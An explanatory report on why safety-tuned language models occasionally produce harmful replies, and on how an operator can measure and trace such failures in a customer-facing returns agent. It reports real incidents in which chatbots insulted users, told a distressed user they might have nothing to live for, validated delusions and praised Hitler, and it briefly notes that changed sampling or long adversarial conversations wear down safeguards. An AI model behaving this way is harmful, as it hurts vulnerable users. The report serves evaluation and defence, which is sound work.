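# Rare Harmful Outputs from Safety-Tuned Language Models, and How to Review a Public-Facing Agent

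## What a rare harmful output is and who is involved

In January 2026 a user asked Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, to debug some code, and it replied "Get lost", according to The Star's *It’s HAL out there*.

A rare harmful output is a reply or action from a language model that meets a written definition of harm and makes up only a tiny share of the model's outputs. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Yuanbao run on language models, which are programs that generate text. The companies that build these models train them extensively to avoid insults and dangerous advice, and the training mostly works. Tencent attributed the Yuanbao replies to "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output", a description that fits rare harmful outputs in general.

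*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) defines a rare event as behaviour that is far from typical but highly significant. To study one, the researchers first choose a function that assigns a value to each finished reply, then specify which unusual values interest them. For harm, the function is a judgement by a person or another model, and the rate of harmful outputs is undefined until someone writes down what that judge should count.

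Harmful outputs arise in three situations. In ordinary use, someone makes a normal request and the model returns something harmful, as with the debugging requests to Yuanbao. Sometimes the input is odd but innocent, such as a garbled courier log, a message that changes language mid-sentence, or a toddler's random typing. And sometimes a person deliberately attacks the model, crafting input to draw out something it would normally withhold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly separates malicious use from malfunctions.

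An attack differs from an odd message in its intent, which the text alone doesn't always reveal. The distinction still matters for measurement. Attackers vary their wording until something works, so their success rate depends largely on how hard they try. Ordinary customers don't do this, so it makes sense to ask how often things go wrong for them. Security teams have their own methods for dealing with attacks. The rest of this report covers the different sort of review needed for harm that occurs in ordinary use or after odd but innocent input.

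Odd input matters as well as ordinary use because small changes in wording can greatly change the risk of a harmful reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting a query with no hostile purpose can shift that probability by several orders of magnitude.

### How a model produces a reply

The first stage of training is pre-training. The provider, the company that trains and supplies the model, runs an enormous quantity of text through a neural network and adjusts the network until it predicts text well. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Nobody has yet trained it to avoid writing the way people do at their worst. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 4.2% of untuned outputs from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, scored above 0.5 on a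 toxicity scale, even when the prompts were not toxic. GPT-2 is very small and very old by current standards, so this figure is not a guide to current products.

The provider then trains the model further, first by showing it examples of good answers, then by rewarding outputs that human raters prefer and penalising those they dislike. Safety tuning is the part of this training that aims to make harmful outputs unlikely. According to Dorman and colleagues, undesirable responses that were frequent in the freshly trained model become atypical and end up in the tails of the distribution of possible outputs, so they can still occur.

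The company that offers the product then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's first message. A shop's system prompt might contain the returns policy, the tone to take and the topics to avoid.

When the user's message arrives, sampling begins. The model works in tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a word or less. At each step it takes in everything so far (the system prompt, the conversation, the reply up to that point) and assigns a probability to every token it knows. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the reply and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

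P(reply | context) = P(token 1 | context) × P(token 2 | context, token 1) × …

Suppose a model answering a grumpy complaint has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the first word of a hostile reply, and a reply that starts this way has a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a full insult instead of returning to a polite tone. The probability of the insult is then one in a million. Sending the same complaint again will almost certainly produce a polite answer, which is why these failures are so hard to reproduce.

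Angell and colleagues gave five small safety-tuned models 313 requests for harmful help, worded without tricks, to measure how much harmful output a single random draw can miss. When the software always chose the most likely token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random draws per request, 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These percentages don't apply to ordinary requests, such as help returning a kettle, because every request in the test asked for something harmful. But an ordinary request can also get a safe answer on most draws and a harmful one on a rare draw. Turning off the randomness wouldn't solve the problem, because the requests in that 1.6% would then get a harmful answer almost every time.

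The phrase "base model" has two meanings. Researchers use it for the product of pre-training, before any tuning for helpfulness or safety. In product meetings, it nearly always means the tuned model on which the company has built its service, which is more clearly called the underlying model. A retailer that applies an alarming statistic about base models in the first sense to its supplier's product overlooks the tuning that product has received since pre-training.

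The underlying model is also only one part of the product a customer uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A system can include a filter, a separate check that blocks harmful messages or replies while the product is running. A harmful output from the model may therefore not reach anyone, so it matters whether a quoted rate describes the model alone or the whole system.

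### Provider, operator and user

Companies often build their customer service chatbots on another company's model. The company that offers the model to the public under its own name is the operator. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses "operators" for those who build on Anthropic's platform and "users" for those who interact with what operators build. OpenAI's comparable *Model Spec* (2025) uses "developer" instead of "operator", and one of its examples is a customer service chatbot for an e-commerce site.

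The provider controls the training data, the safety tuning and the release of new versions. It also sets rules that outrank the operator's. In OpenAI's scheme, root rules come first and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by the developer's instructions and then the user's. (OpenAI reserves "system message" for its own layer, so the operator's system prompt counts as a developer message.) The provider does not fully control how the model behaves. Askell and Carlsmith concede that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document's ideals, and OpenAI admits that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

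The operator chooses the underlying model and writes the system prompt. It also decides which tools the agent can use, which documents it can consult, which extra filters sit between the agent and the customer, and when a human takes over. Tools raise the stakes because a deleted file or a sent email may be impossible to undo, whereas a wrong sentence can be corrected later. An operator that only rents access to a model cannot normally undo the provider's training, but it can do a lot to limit the situations the model faces.

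Each party sees only part of the interaction. The operator may not know that the provider has inserted its own system messages, and may never receive the model's hidden reasoning. Users typically see their own messages and the replies. The model cannot tell whether it is talking to a person, or how its text relates to what appears on that person's screen. Outside researchers have even less access. OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that real conversations are private, so the most informative evidence often stays with the lab that built the model.

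Neither company knows from the text alone that the customer is fourteen, was widowed last week, or is holding a leaking battery while reading the answer. Neither finds out about a harmful reply if nobody reports it and nobody reads the log. The model also has no setting that shows the chance of an insult, so somebody has to estimate the failure rate by generating replies and judging them.

### A returns agent with 160,000 replies a day

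A public-facing agent is a product built on a language model that talks to members of the public and may also act through tools. A retailer might use one to run its returns desk, where it explains refund deadlines, looks up orders, issues postage labels and approves small refunds. In this example, the agent handles 20,000 conversations a day with 8 replies in each, or 160,000 replies a day, and one reply in a million is harmful.

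The expected number of harmful replies is the volume multiplied by the failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies the same rule to deployed models. For the retailer, this gives 160,000 × 0.000001 = 0.16 harmful replies a day, or about one every six days and 58 a year. At the same rate, a service with a billion replies a day would have 1,000 harmful ones a day.

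| Failure rate per reply | Returns agent, per day | Returns agent, per year | Service with a billion replies, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.6 | 584 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.16 | 58 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.016 | 6 | 100 |

The expected number of harmful outputs is an average, and it is easy to confuse with the probability of at least one. Angell and colleagues make this mistake. For a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, they correctly calculate an average of one harmful output a day, but then give the same figure as the approximate probability of at least one. That probability is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. The two figures are close only when the expected number is well below one.

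If failures are independent, the returns agent has about a 15% chance of producing at least one harmful reply on a given day, 67% in a given week and over 99% in thirty days. About a third of weeks will pass without one, so a clean first week gives a manager very little evidence that the agent is safe.

Ordinary testing is likely to miss failures this rare. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with deployed models that may process billions of queries a day. If one reply in a million is harmful, a test of 5,000 replies has roughly a 0.5% chance of finding even one. Far larger tests have limits too. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes having a new model answer real past conversations. In its experiments, the method's lower limit was a rate of about 1 in 200,000 messages,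 which is five times the rate behind the retailer's 58 harmful replies a year.

### Rare per what, and in which traffic

A rate of "one in a million" is unclear without a unit. For the returns agent, one harmful reply per million is about one affected conversation in 125,000, since each conversation contains eight replies. If a typical customer has four conversations a year, it is about one affected customer in 31,000 each year. All three rates refer to the same 58 events. If a supplier quotes the rate per reply and the buyer takes it as the rate per customer, the product will sound 32 times safer than it is.

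Those conversions assume that failures are spread evenly, but failures may well cluster. The Yuanbao user, for example, reported insults twice within two hours. If failures do cluster, fewer conversations go wrong than calculated, but those that do are worse.

The kind of traffic matters even more. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced 63.4 cases of harassment, 39.0 of hate and 3.7 of self-harm content per 100,000 replies in everyday ChatGPT conversations. On prompts that OpenAI had collected because they had led models to misbehave, the same model's unsafe share for harassment was 21.0%, roughly 330 times the everyday figure. This comparison covers only one model and one category of harm.

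Applied to the retailer's 160,000 daily replies, the everyday figure predicts about 101 harassing replies a day, which is hardly believable for a returns desk. People bring requests to ChatGPT that no shop ever receives. Williams and colleagues also excluded temporary chats, employee traffic, the enterprise product, conversations with file attachments, and everything that came through the API, the connection by which outside companies build on the model. An agent like the retailer's would fall in that last group. Their rates also drifted over time, so a rate should be reported with its dates. For the median category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt complicate that comparison.

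The overall rate of harm depends on the mix of messages. Suppose 99% of the retailer's messages are plain and lead to harm once in ten million replies, while 1% are odd and lead to harm once in ten thousand. The overall rate is then about 1.1 per million, and the odd messages account for about nine-tenths of it. If odd messages double to 2% in January, when people try to return presents that somebody else ordered, the overall rate rises to 2.1 per million, even though the model hasn't changed.

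The definition of failure can change the measured failure rate just as much. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* compares models on 90 prompts, with 9,000 outputs per model, under three definitions. The strictest counts only harmful answers, the next adds failures to refuse, and the broadest also adds gibberish. GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14% of cases. The gap between the two models therefore depends on which definition the tester picks.

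For the retailer, a checkable rate might be no more than one reply per million that insults a customer or gives unsafe handling advice. The retailer would count these replies after filtering, across all customer messages to the returns agent between January and March.

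## Why safety tuning leaves rare failures behind

Safety tuning makes harmful replies unlikely but doesn't remove the model's ability to write them. During pre-training, the model learned how people insult each other and what bad advice sounds like, and it retains that knowledge when a retailer uses it to handle returns. An unlucky random sample, an odd phrasing, a long conversation, or a line the retailer added to the system prompt can each lead to a harmful reply.

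### Why the probability never reaches zero

At each step the network gives every token a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(score of that token) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all tokens

The exponential of any finite number is greater than zero, so every token keeps some probability. Tuning can greatly lower the score of an insult, but only a score of minus infinity would rule the insult out.

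Training also has less effect on a harmful output as that output becomes rarer. When a model learns from an example of a good answer, the example pushes down the score of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability. A hostile word with a 2% chance is therefore pushed down 200 times as hard as one with a 0.01% chance. Training by reward and penalty has a similar limit, because raters can only penalise replies that the model writes. If an insult appears once in a million replies, a training run that collects 100,000 replies has about a 10% chance of containing it. The model can still learn to avoid that insult from penalties on similar replies, which is presumably why tuning works as well as it does.

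Many tuning methods also hold the model back on purpose. As Dorman and colleagues note, they combine a reward for good replies with a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. In theory, the ideal result of such training is

P(reply after tuning) ∝ P(reply before tuning) × exp(reward ÷ β)

where ∝ means "proportional to" and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an insult had a 1 in 1,000 chance before tuning and earns 7β less reward than an ordinary reply. Since exp(−7) is about 0.0009, its chance after tuning is roughly one in a million. A harsher reward would make it rarer, but no finite reward makes it impossible.

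Real training only approximates this formula. Dorman and colleagues explain why a tail exists, but they tested their methods on a tiny model that writes children's stories, so their results don't measure how often a commercial chatbot's outputs fall in that tail.

### What temperature and cut-offs prevent

An operator can often adjust the sampling, usually by changing the temperature, a number the software divides every score by before applying softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a lower one favours the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads the probability more evenly. The table shows the effect on a toy model that has only four possible first words for its reply to a complaint, the last of which is hostile.

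| First word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 70% | 88.3% | 53.3% |
| Thanks | 25% | 11.3% | 31.8% |
| Unfortunately | 4.99% | 0.45% | 14.2% |
| Seriously | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 55 million | 1 in 157 |

Halving the temperature makes the hostile opening about 5,500 times rarer, and doubling it makes the opening 64 times more common.

A cut-off can remove it altogether. In top-p sampling, a common method, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total and discards the rest. If the total is 99%, the first three words in the table reach that total, so "Seriously" can't occur.

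But a model can produce an insult without using any rare words. Six words in a row with a 10% chance each also have a combined chance of one in a million. A 95% cut-off would discard none of them, because the more likely words at each step add up to no more than 90%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would help much more. If a single polite word had the other 90% each time, the chance of each hostile word would fall from 10% to about 1.2%, and the chance of all six together would fall to about 3 in a trillion.

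Both settings favour whatever is already likely, which is sometimes the harmful reply. Suppose that after a bitter exchange a hostile opening has a 60% chance and an apology has 40%. At a temperature of 0.5, the hostile opening rises to 69%, and software that takes only the most likely token will choose it every time. The harmful answers that Angell and colleagues got with randomness turned off were failures of this kind. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest of their five models, gave harmful answers to about 52 of the 313 requests.

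A tester who sends the right message will see a repeatable failure at once. But testing an agent at one sampling setting and launching it at another can miss failures. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists a changed sampling method among the simple changes that earlier researchers had used to defeat safety training. A retailer that runs its agent at a temperature of 1 should test it at 1, even though the results will vary more between runs.

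### Asking each question once

The share of requests with a harmful answer also jumped after 10,000 draws for three other models in that experiment. It rose from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, and from 16.6% to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B. Llama-3.1-8B also started at 1.6%, so it and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe with a single answer per request, and the difference between them appears only with repeated draws.

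Part of the rise could come from grading mistakes. A small language model graded every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted 0.75 or more as harmful. If the grader wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would have at least one flagged answer after 10,000 draws, even from a perfectly safe model. But Olmo-3-7B's total was much lower than Llama's, so if the grader makes false alarms equally often on every model, they can account for at most 17.9 of Llama's 74.0 percentage points.

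None of the five models reasons before answering, and these figures all come from harmful requests. Angell and colleagues also tested two of the models on harmless questions, looking for flattering agreement and invented facts. One question asked about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, an animal that doesn't exist. Both faults occurred, flattery much less often than invention, but the 20 questions used for each fault were leading. The researchers expect a typical harmless prompt to have a negligible chance of producing either fault. The experiment therefore shows that a safe first answer is weak evidence that the next 10,000 will be safe, but it doesn't show how often a returns agent would go wrong.

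Test sets vary in how many different messages they include and how many responses are sampled for each. Sending 10,000 different messages once each will tend to find messages that fail often, while sending ten messages 1,000 times each can find a failure that occurs in one response in 500, if one of those ten messages can produce it.

### Small changes of wording

The choice of those ten messages matters a lot. Angell and colleagues asked another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without changing the meaning or adding tricks. Grok-3 refused to reword the other four, which concerned biosecurity. They then estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each version with a statistical method that needs far fewer sampled answers than counting failures directly.

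Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. Qwen2.5-7B's estimate rose from 1 in 5,000 to 45% on the same question, and from zero to 14% on another about making someone feel inferior because of their gender.

These are the worst cases out of 25, so a typical rewording changes the probability less. But the worst cases still account for most of the average risk. Suppose users choose evenly among 25 wordings, 24 with a one-in-a-million risk and one with a 19% risk. The average risk is then about 0.76%, or 1 in 130. A tester who tried one of the safer wordings would underestimate this average by a factor of several thousand.

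The smallest estimates are somewhat doubtful. One is 5 in a trillion, which is too rare to check by sampling answers and counting the harmful ones. The high estimates are easier to check. When Angell and colleagues sampled answers to the wordings they had estimated to be the most dangerous, harmful answers appeared after fewer draws.

These factors may not apply to ordinary messages. "My kettle leaks" and "kettle's dripping, sort it" make the same harmless request, so the difference in results between them may be much smaller. Testing both is still easy. A retailer can take the complaints that matter most, such as a damaged battery or a refused refund, and collect the different ways real customers phrase them.

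### Refusals and what lies behind them

One explanation for why a change of wording matters so much is that tuning mostly changes the opening of a reply, which researchers called shallow safety alignment. A reply that begins with a refusal will normally continue to refuse. If the first few words don't contain a refusal, the rest of the reply may be much the same as it would have been before tuning.

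The one-in-a-million insult described earlier had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting and a 1 in 100 chance of continuing once started. If tuning had affected only the first word, the chance of continuing might be 1 in 2, and the insult would occur once in 20,000 replies, 50 times as often.

The idea that safeguards rest on fragile, surface-level refusals dates from around 2024. Orgad and colleagues cite two papers from that year in support of it, and a third for the finding that refusal can depend on only a few directions in a model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. If refusal is that narrow, even a message that isn't hostile can fail to trigger it by looking different enough from the messages that do.

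Orgad and colleagues then looked for what produces harmful text once refusal has failed. They disabled the safeguards in versions of three open models and collected harmful answers from them. They estimated how much each weight, an adjustable number in the network, contributed to those answers, and set the most important weights to zero, sparing any that also mattered for ordinary tasks. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful answers, even under strong attacks.

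The same weights contributed to very different kinds of harmful output. When the researchers removed the weights they had identified using malware requests, the models also produced less hate speech and fewer instructions for physical harm. The altered models could still recognise a harmful request and explain what was wrong with it. Retraining them on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful behaviour.

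These results support half of the shallow account. The ability to write harmful text survives tuning, since otherwise there would be nothing to remove, but tuning changes more than the opening words. The weights behind harmful answers were easier to separate from the rest in tuned models than in the untuned versions, and this separation emerged gradually over the training stages of OLMo-3-7B. Orgad and colleagues note that these weights are necessary for harmful answers but aren't the whole mechanism, because a model left with only those weights stops working.

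The experiment tested harmful requests, mostly under attack. We don't know whether the same weights are involved when a model insults a customer who is politely returning a kettle. Removing the weights also made the models more cautious, so they refused more harmless questions about personal finance. A retailer that rents its model can't remove weights, but it can have its graders read each reply to the end, because a polite first sentence is little guarantee that the rest will be polite.

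### Drift in long conversations

A model's default manner can also change during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this inside three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They recorded each model's activations while it answered as itself and while it played characters from a list of 275, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost. The difference between the average activations in the two cases defined a line, the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position on it showed how close the model was to its usual role.

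They then had other models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models being tested stayed near their usual role in coding and writing conversations, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Requests for a specific task, a technical explanation or an edit kept them near that role. Emotional disclosures and demands that they reflect on their own nature moved them away from it.

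Drift made harmful answers more likely, but not certain. In a separate test, the researchers gave a model a role in the first turn and asked it a harmful question in the second. How far the model had drifted by its first reply correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers that followed (r = 0.39 to 0.52), accounting for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Models that stayed near the Assistant end very rarely gave a harmful answer.

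A further experiment gives stronger evidence of causation. Lu and colleagues forced the activations of two models to stay within their usual range, which cut harmful answers to role-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of general ability. They also replayed several worrying conversations with this limit in place. Qwen had originally told a simulated user with growing delusions, "You're not losing touch with reality", but gave a more measured answer under the limit. Llama had encouraged another simulated user's suicidal thoughts, but under the limit it recognised the user's distress.

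None of the three was a frontier model, all ran without step-by-step reasoning, and simulated users may not talk like real ones. But OpenAI had already described something similar in ChatGPT. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that the safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly offers a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages gives an answer that goes against its safeguards.

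OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update reduced undesired replies by 65–80%, which leaves 20–35% of them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announces further changes to address risk that emerges gradually over a conversation.

A model can also follow an operator's instructions less closely as a conversation gets longer. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B, talking to a copy of itself, drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds. According to Lu and colleagues, the researchers who ran the experiment attributed this to "attention decay", meaning that the model gave the system prompt less attention as the conversation went on. Newer models may follow their instructions for longer. The returns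 agent's conversations average eight replies, so the retailer should check whether the agent still follows its rule about leaking batteries in the eighth reply.

The steepest declines in safety come from a test with a hostile user. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open models by having a second copy of each press for one of two harmful goals. At the first reply, 85–100% of answers were safe. By the sixth reply the share had fallen to 38–61%, and by the fifty-first to 15–44%. These results show that a safe first reply doesn't predict safe later ones, but they don't measure how often an agent at a returns desk would fail, because ordinary customers don't press for harmful advice through 51 replies.

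The two experiments give conflicting evidence about how much the earlier turns of a long conversation matter. Lu and colleagues could predict a model's position on the axis fairly well from the latest user message alone (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), which suggests that a model recovers when the subject changes. Salmani and Lewis found that safety kept falling even as the user's messages became milder, and they suspect that the model's earlier concessions make further ones more likely.

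The latest message in a conversation depends on everything before it, and a mild message can still serve a harmful goal, which complicates both results. The two teams also measured different things, a position inside the network and the safety of the text. A tester can distinguish between the explanations for a particular product by sending a troublesome last message twice, once with the full history and once on its own.

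Lu and colleagues' list of subjects is fairly reassuring for the retailer, since most returns conversations are specific tasks. But someone whose husband has just died may write at length about him while returning his coat. That is the kind of conversation in which the three models drifted.

### Unfamiliar contexts

Safety tuning teaches a model from examples, and the good behaviour it learns often doesn't carry over to situations the examples didn't include. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

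How well safety training carries over to new situations depends partly on the training material. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a May 2026 study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers trained older Claude models in several ways and tested them on fictional dilemmas in which a model might misbehave. Training on cases very like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas, which is much less like the test, cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero. A provider can therefore do well on a known safety test without having fixed much else, and an operator can't tell from the score alone whether that has happened.

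Developers face the same problem when they use a model in a new way. In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, it behaved in unwanted ways that the existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI's staff hadn't anticipated this behaviour, although they know the model better than any customer could. The company paused access and wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen.

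Less-used languages and garbled text are plausible weak points for the same reason. Tuning examples are probably much scarcer in Welsh than in English, and few people would think to write one that replies politely to half a courier log. The evidence in this section doesn't show how much this matters. Angell and colleagues' rewordings were fluent, and they show only that a model can be very sensitive to the form of a message. A retailer with Welsh-speaking customers has to measure the failure rate in Welsh, because it may differ from the rate in English.

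### What operators add

Operators can weaken a provider's safety tuning without meaning to. A clear public example is Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without any prompting (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). xAI was both provider and operator, and it attributed the failure to its work as operator.

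According to xAI's explanation, quoted by Engadget, an update to code upstream of Grok reactivated a set of deprecated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and they stayed live for 16 hours. xAI said that after the offensive posts appeared, it ran experiments on the instructions and identified three lines as responsible. These were instructions to tell it like it is without fear of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to write engaging replies that sounded human.

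According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement above its core values in some circumstances and to reinforce whatever users had already said in a thread, including hate speech. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. A retailer could easily write something close to the last two to make its agent sound less scripted, and the agent would then have instructions to match the tone of even the angriest customers.

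KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces part of xAI's statement, in which the company called the cause of the posts "independent of the underlying language model". That is hard to accept in full. xAI's experiments support the claim that the instructions triggered the posts, but the underlying model wrote them, and a different model might have followed the same instructions without praising Hitler. To show independence, xAI would need to have tested the instructions on several models. Its explanation is still unusually useful because it identifies particular lines in the instructions and describes how staff found them.

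A role in the system prompt can change how often a model gives harmful answers, as Lu and colleagues found in a controlled two-turn test. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the usual Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. A retailer that wants its agent to be a cheeky shop assistant should test the cheeky version, since results for the plain model won't cover it.

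Fine-tuning, or further training on an operator's own examples, carries a less visible risk. Researchers have found that training a model on misaligned answers in one narrow field can make it misbehave in unrelated ones, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues identified a small set of weights that contributes to this effect. When they removed those weights before fine-tuning, the model still learned the narrow behaviour but misbehaved less on other subjects.

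That evidence concerns deliberately bad training data. A retailer would more likely use transcripts from its own staff, a few of whom were sarcastic. It is uncertain whether a little sarcasm would have a similar effect, so it is sensible to repeat the whole safety test after fine-tuning, including on subjects the new examples didn't cover.

### Tracing one incident to a cause

Experiments on open models support most of these causes: rare draws, wording, the weights behind harmful answers, drift, and roles in the system prompt. It is much harder to tell which cause produced a particular insult in a deployed product. xAI reported experiments on the faulty instructions in Grok's case. Without similar experiments, an explanation for a public incident is only plausible.

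Yuanbao insulted a user twice within two hours. If the user received 50 replies in that time and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being an insult, the chance of two or more insults would be about 1 in 800 million. Coincidence is therefore unlikely, even with a very large number of users. Something in the conversation or the product probably raised the rate, but outsiders can't tell whether it was the wording, the history or an instruction.

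An operator with a full record of the conversation can replay it many times, with and without a single change, and compare the failure rates.

| Change to the recorded conversation | Likely contributor if failures become much rarer |
|---|---|
| Reword the last message, keeping its meaning | The wording |
| Remove the earlier messages | The conversation's history |
| Remove lines from the system prompt, one at a time | The operator's instructions |
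| Replace the fine-tuned model with the provider's original | The fine-tuning |
| Lower the temperature | Random draws of unlikely words |

Causes can combine, so more than one change may help. For example, Grok's instructions to match the tone of a thread led to harmful replies when the thread was already hateful, and removing either the instructions or the earlier posts might have prevented a given reply. A replay of the exchange must use the same model version, settings and retrieved documents as the original, so the operator has to store them before anything goes wrong.

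The method works only when the failure is common enough to observe. If the unchanged conversation produces an insult in 30 of 100 replays and the version without its history produces none, the history clearly matters. But if the unchanged conversation produces no insults in 10,000 replays, the operator learns that the failure is rare in that exact context and has no baseline for comparing the other versions.

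## What user reports reveal and what they miss

Only the company that runs a chatbot can replay a failed conversation in full. Everyone else depends on reports that users publish. These reports are often the first public sign of a failure, but they rarely show what caused it and can't show how often it happens.

### Public cases from 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 several people posted disturbing replies from Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. Davalos and Bass (2024), in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*, describe a Reddit user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder and asked Copilot not to use emojis, saying they would cause "extreme pain". Copilot used one, apologised for the accident, used three more, and then wrote "I don't care if you live or die". Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, posted an exchange on X in which he asked Copilot whether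 he should "end it all". Copilot first told him he had a lot to live for, then suggested that maybe he had nothing to live for, and ended with a devil emoji.

Microsoft said it had investigated and strengthened its filters. It said the behaviour was "limited to a small number of prompts that were intentionally crafted" to get around its safety systems. Fraser denied using any trick. He may well have been testing Copilot, but someone in real distress could send the same question. Microsoft's statement doesn't explain why such a plain question got that reply.

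In November 2024, Google's Gemini told a graduate student "You are a burden on society" and ended the message with "Please die. Please." Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* reports that the exchange surfaced on Reddit before CBS News covered it, but doesn't include what the student had been asking. Google acknowledged that the message broke its guidelines and said it appeared to be "an isolated incident specific to this conversation", but didn't explain what in the conversation had led to the message.

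Google also moved to stop anyone sharing or continuing that conversation. This was a reasonable precaution with such a message, but it made the earlier messages harder for outsiders to study. Tom's Guide speculates about possible causes, such as misread input, a filter failure or odd training data. One exchange can't show whether a failure is isolated. To find out, Google would have to search its logs for similar messages, and it was still investigating when it made its statement.

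The Yuanbao insults of January 2026 became public when a user called Jianghan posted screenshots and a screen recording on RedNote, a Chinese social network. Besides "Get lost", the replies called one coding request "dumb" and included "Can't you debug it yourself?" Jianghan said the requests contained no prohibited or sensitive language. The Star reports that Tencent apologised in the comments the next day. Some people suspected that an employee had typed the insults, but Tencent said it found no evidence of this in its system logs. The original post had disappeared by Monday morning, though copies kept circulating.

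TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, adds that Tencent said the malfunction was unrelated to the user's actions. It also reports that multiple users shared screenshots, whereas The Star mentions only Jianghan. It is unclear whether several people received insults or passed on the same ones.

A few weeks later, on Chinese New Year's Eve, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive image. After he asked for several changes, Yuanbao replaced the greeting with an obscene insult about his mother. Tencent apologised again and, TechNode reports, attributed the insult to abnormal outputs during multi-turn interactions. This describes when the failure happened but doesn't identify its cause. Microsoft had also treated long conversations as a risk in 2023, temporarily limiting their length after its Bing chatbot gave a series of strange, highly personal replies.

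Tencent had promised in January to prevent similar incidents, so it matters whether the two cases had the same cause. Tencent's explanation does not make this clear. A filter that checks chat replies, for example, might not read the words inside an image.

The newest case involves an AI job interviewer with an animated face. Tangermann's *Footage of AI Job Interviewer Going Berserk Is Genuinely Terrifying* (2026) describes an October 2026 TikTok video in which a user called The Dreadful Studio answered the interviewer's questions in an invented language. The interviewer's replies included "This is an absolute waste of my time" and speculation that he was having a breakdown or couldn't speak English. IBTimes UK's *Man Ragebaits AI Interviewer With Gibberish Answers and Almost Made It 'Cry'* (2026) also presents the gibberish as deliberate.

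We don't know which company built the interviewer or which employer used it, and as far as we know, neither has commented. The clip may not come from a real job application. The hostile tone could have come from the model unprompted, or from an instruction to act as a demanding manager. One Reddit user noticed that the face smiled while the man spoke and frowned when the interviewer replied. This suggests that the product could show a stern expression, but not that anyone meant it to accompany insults.

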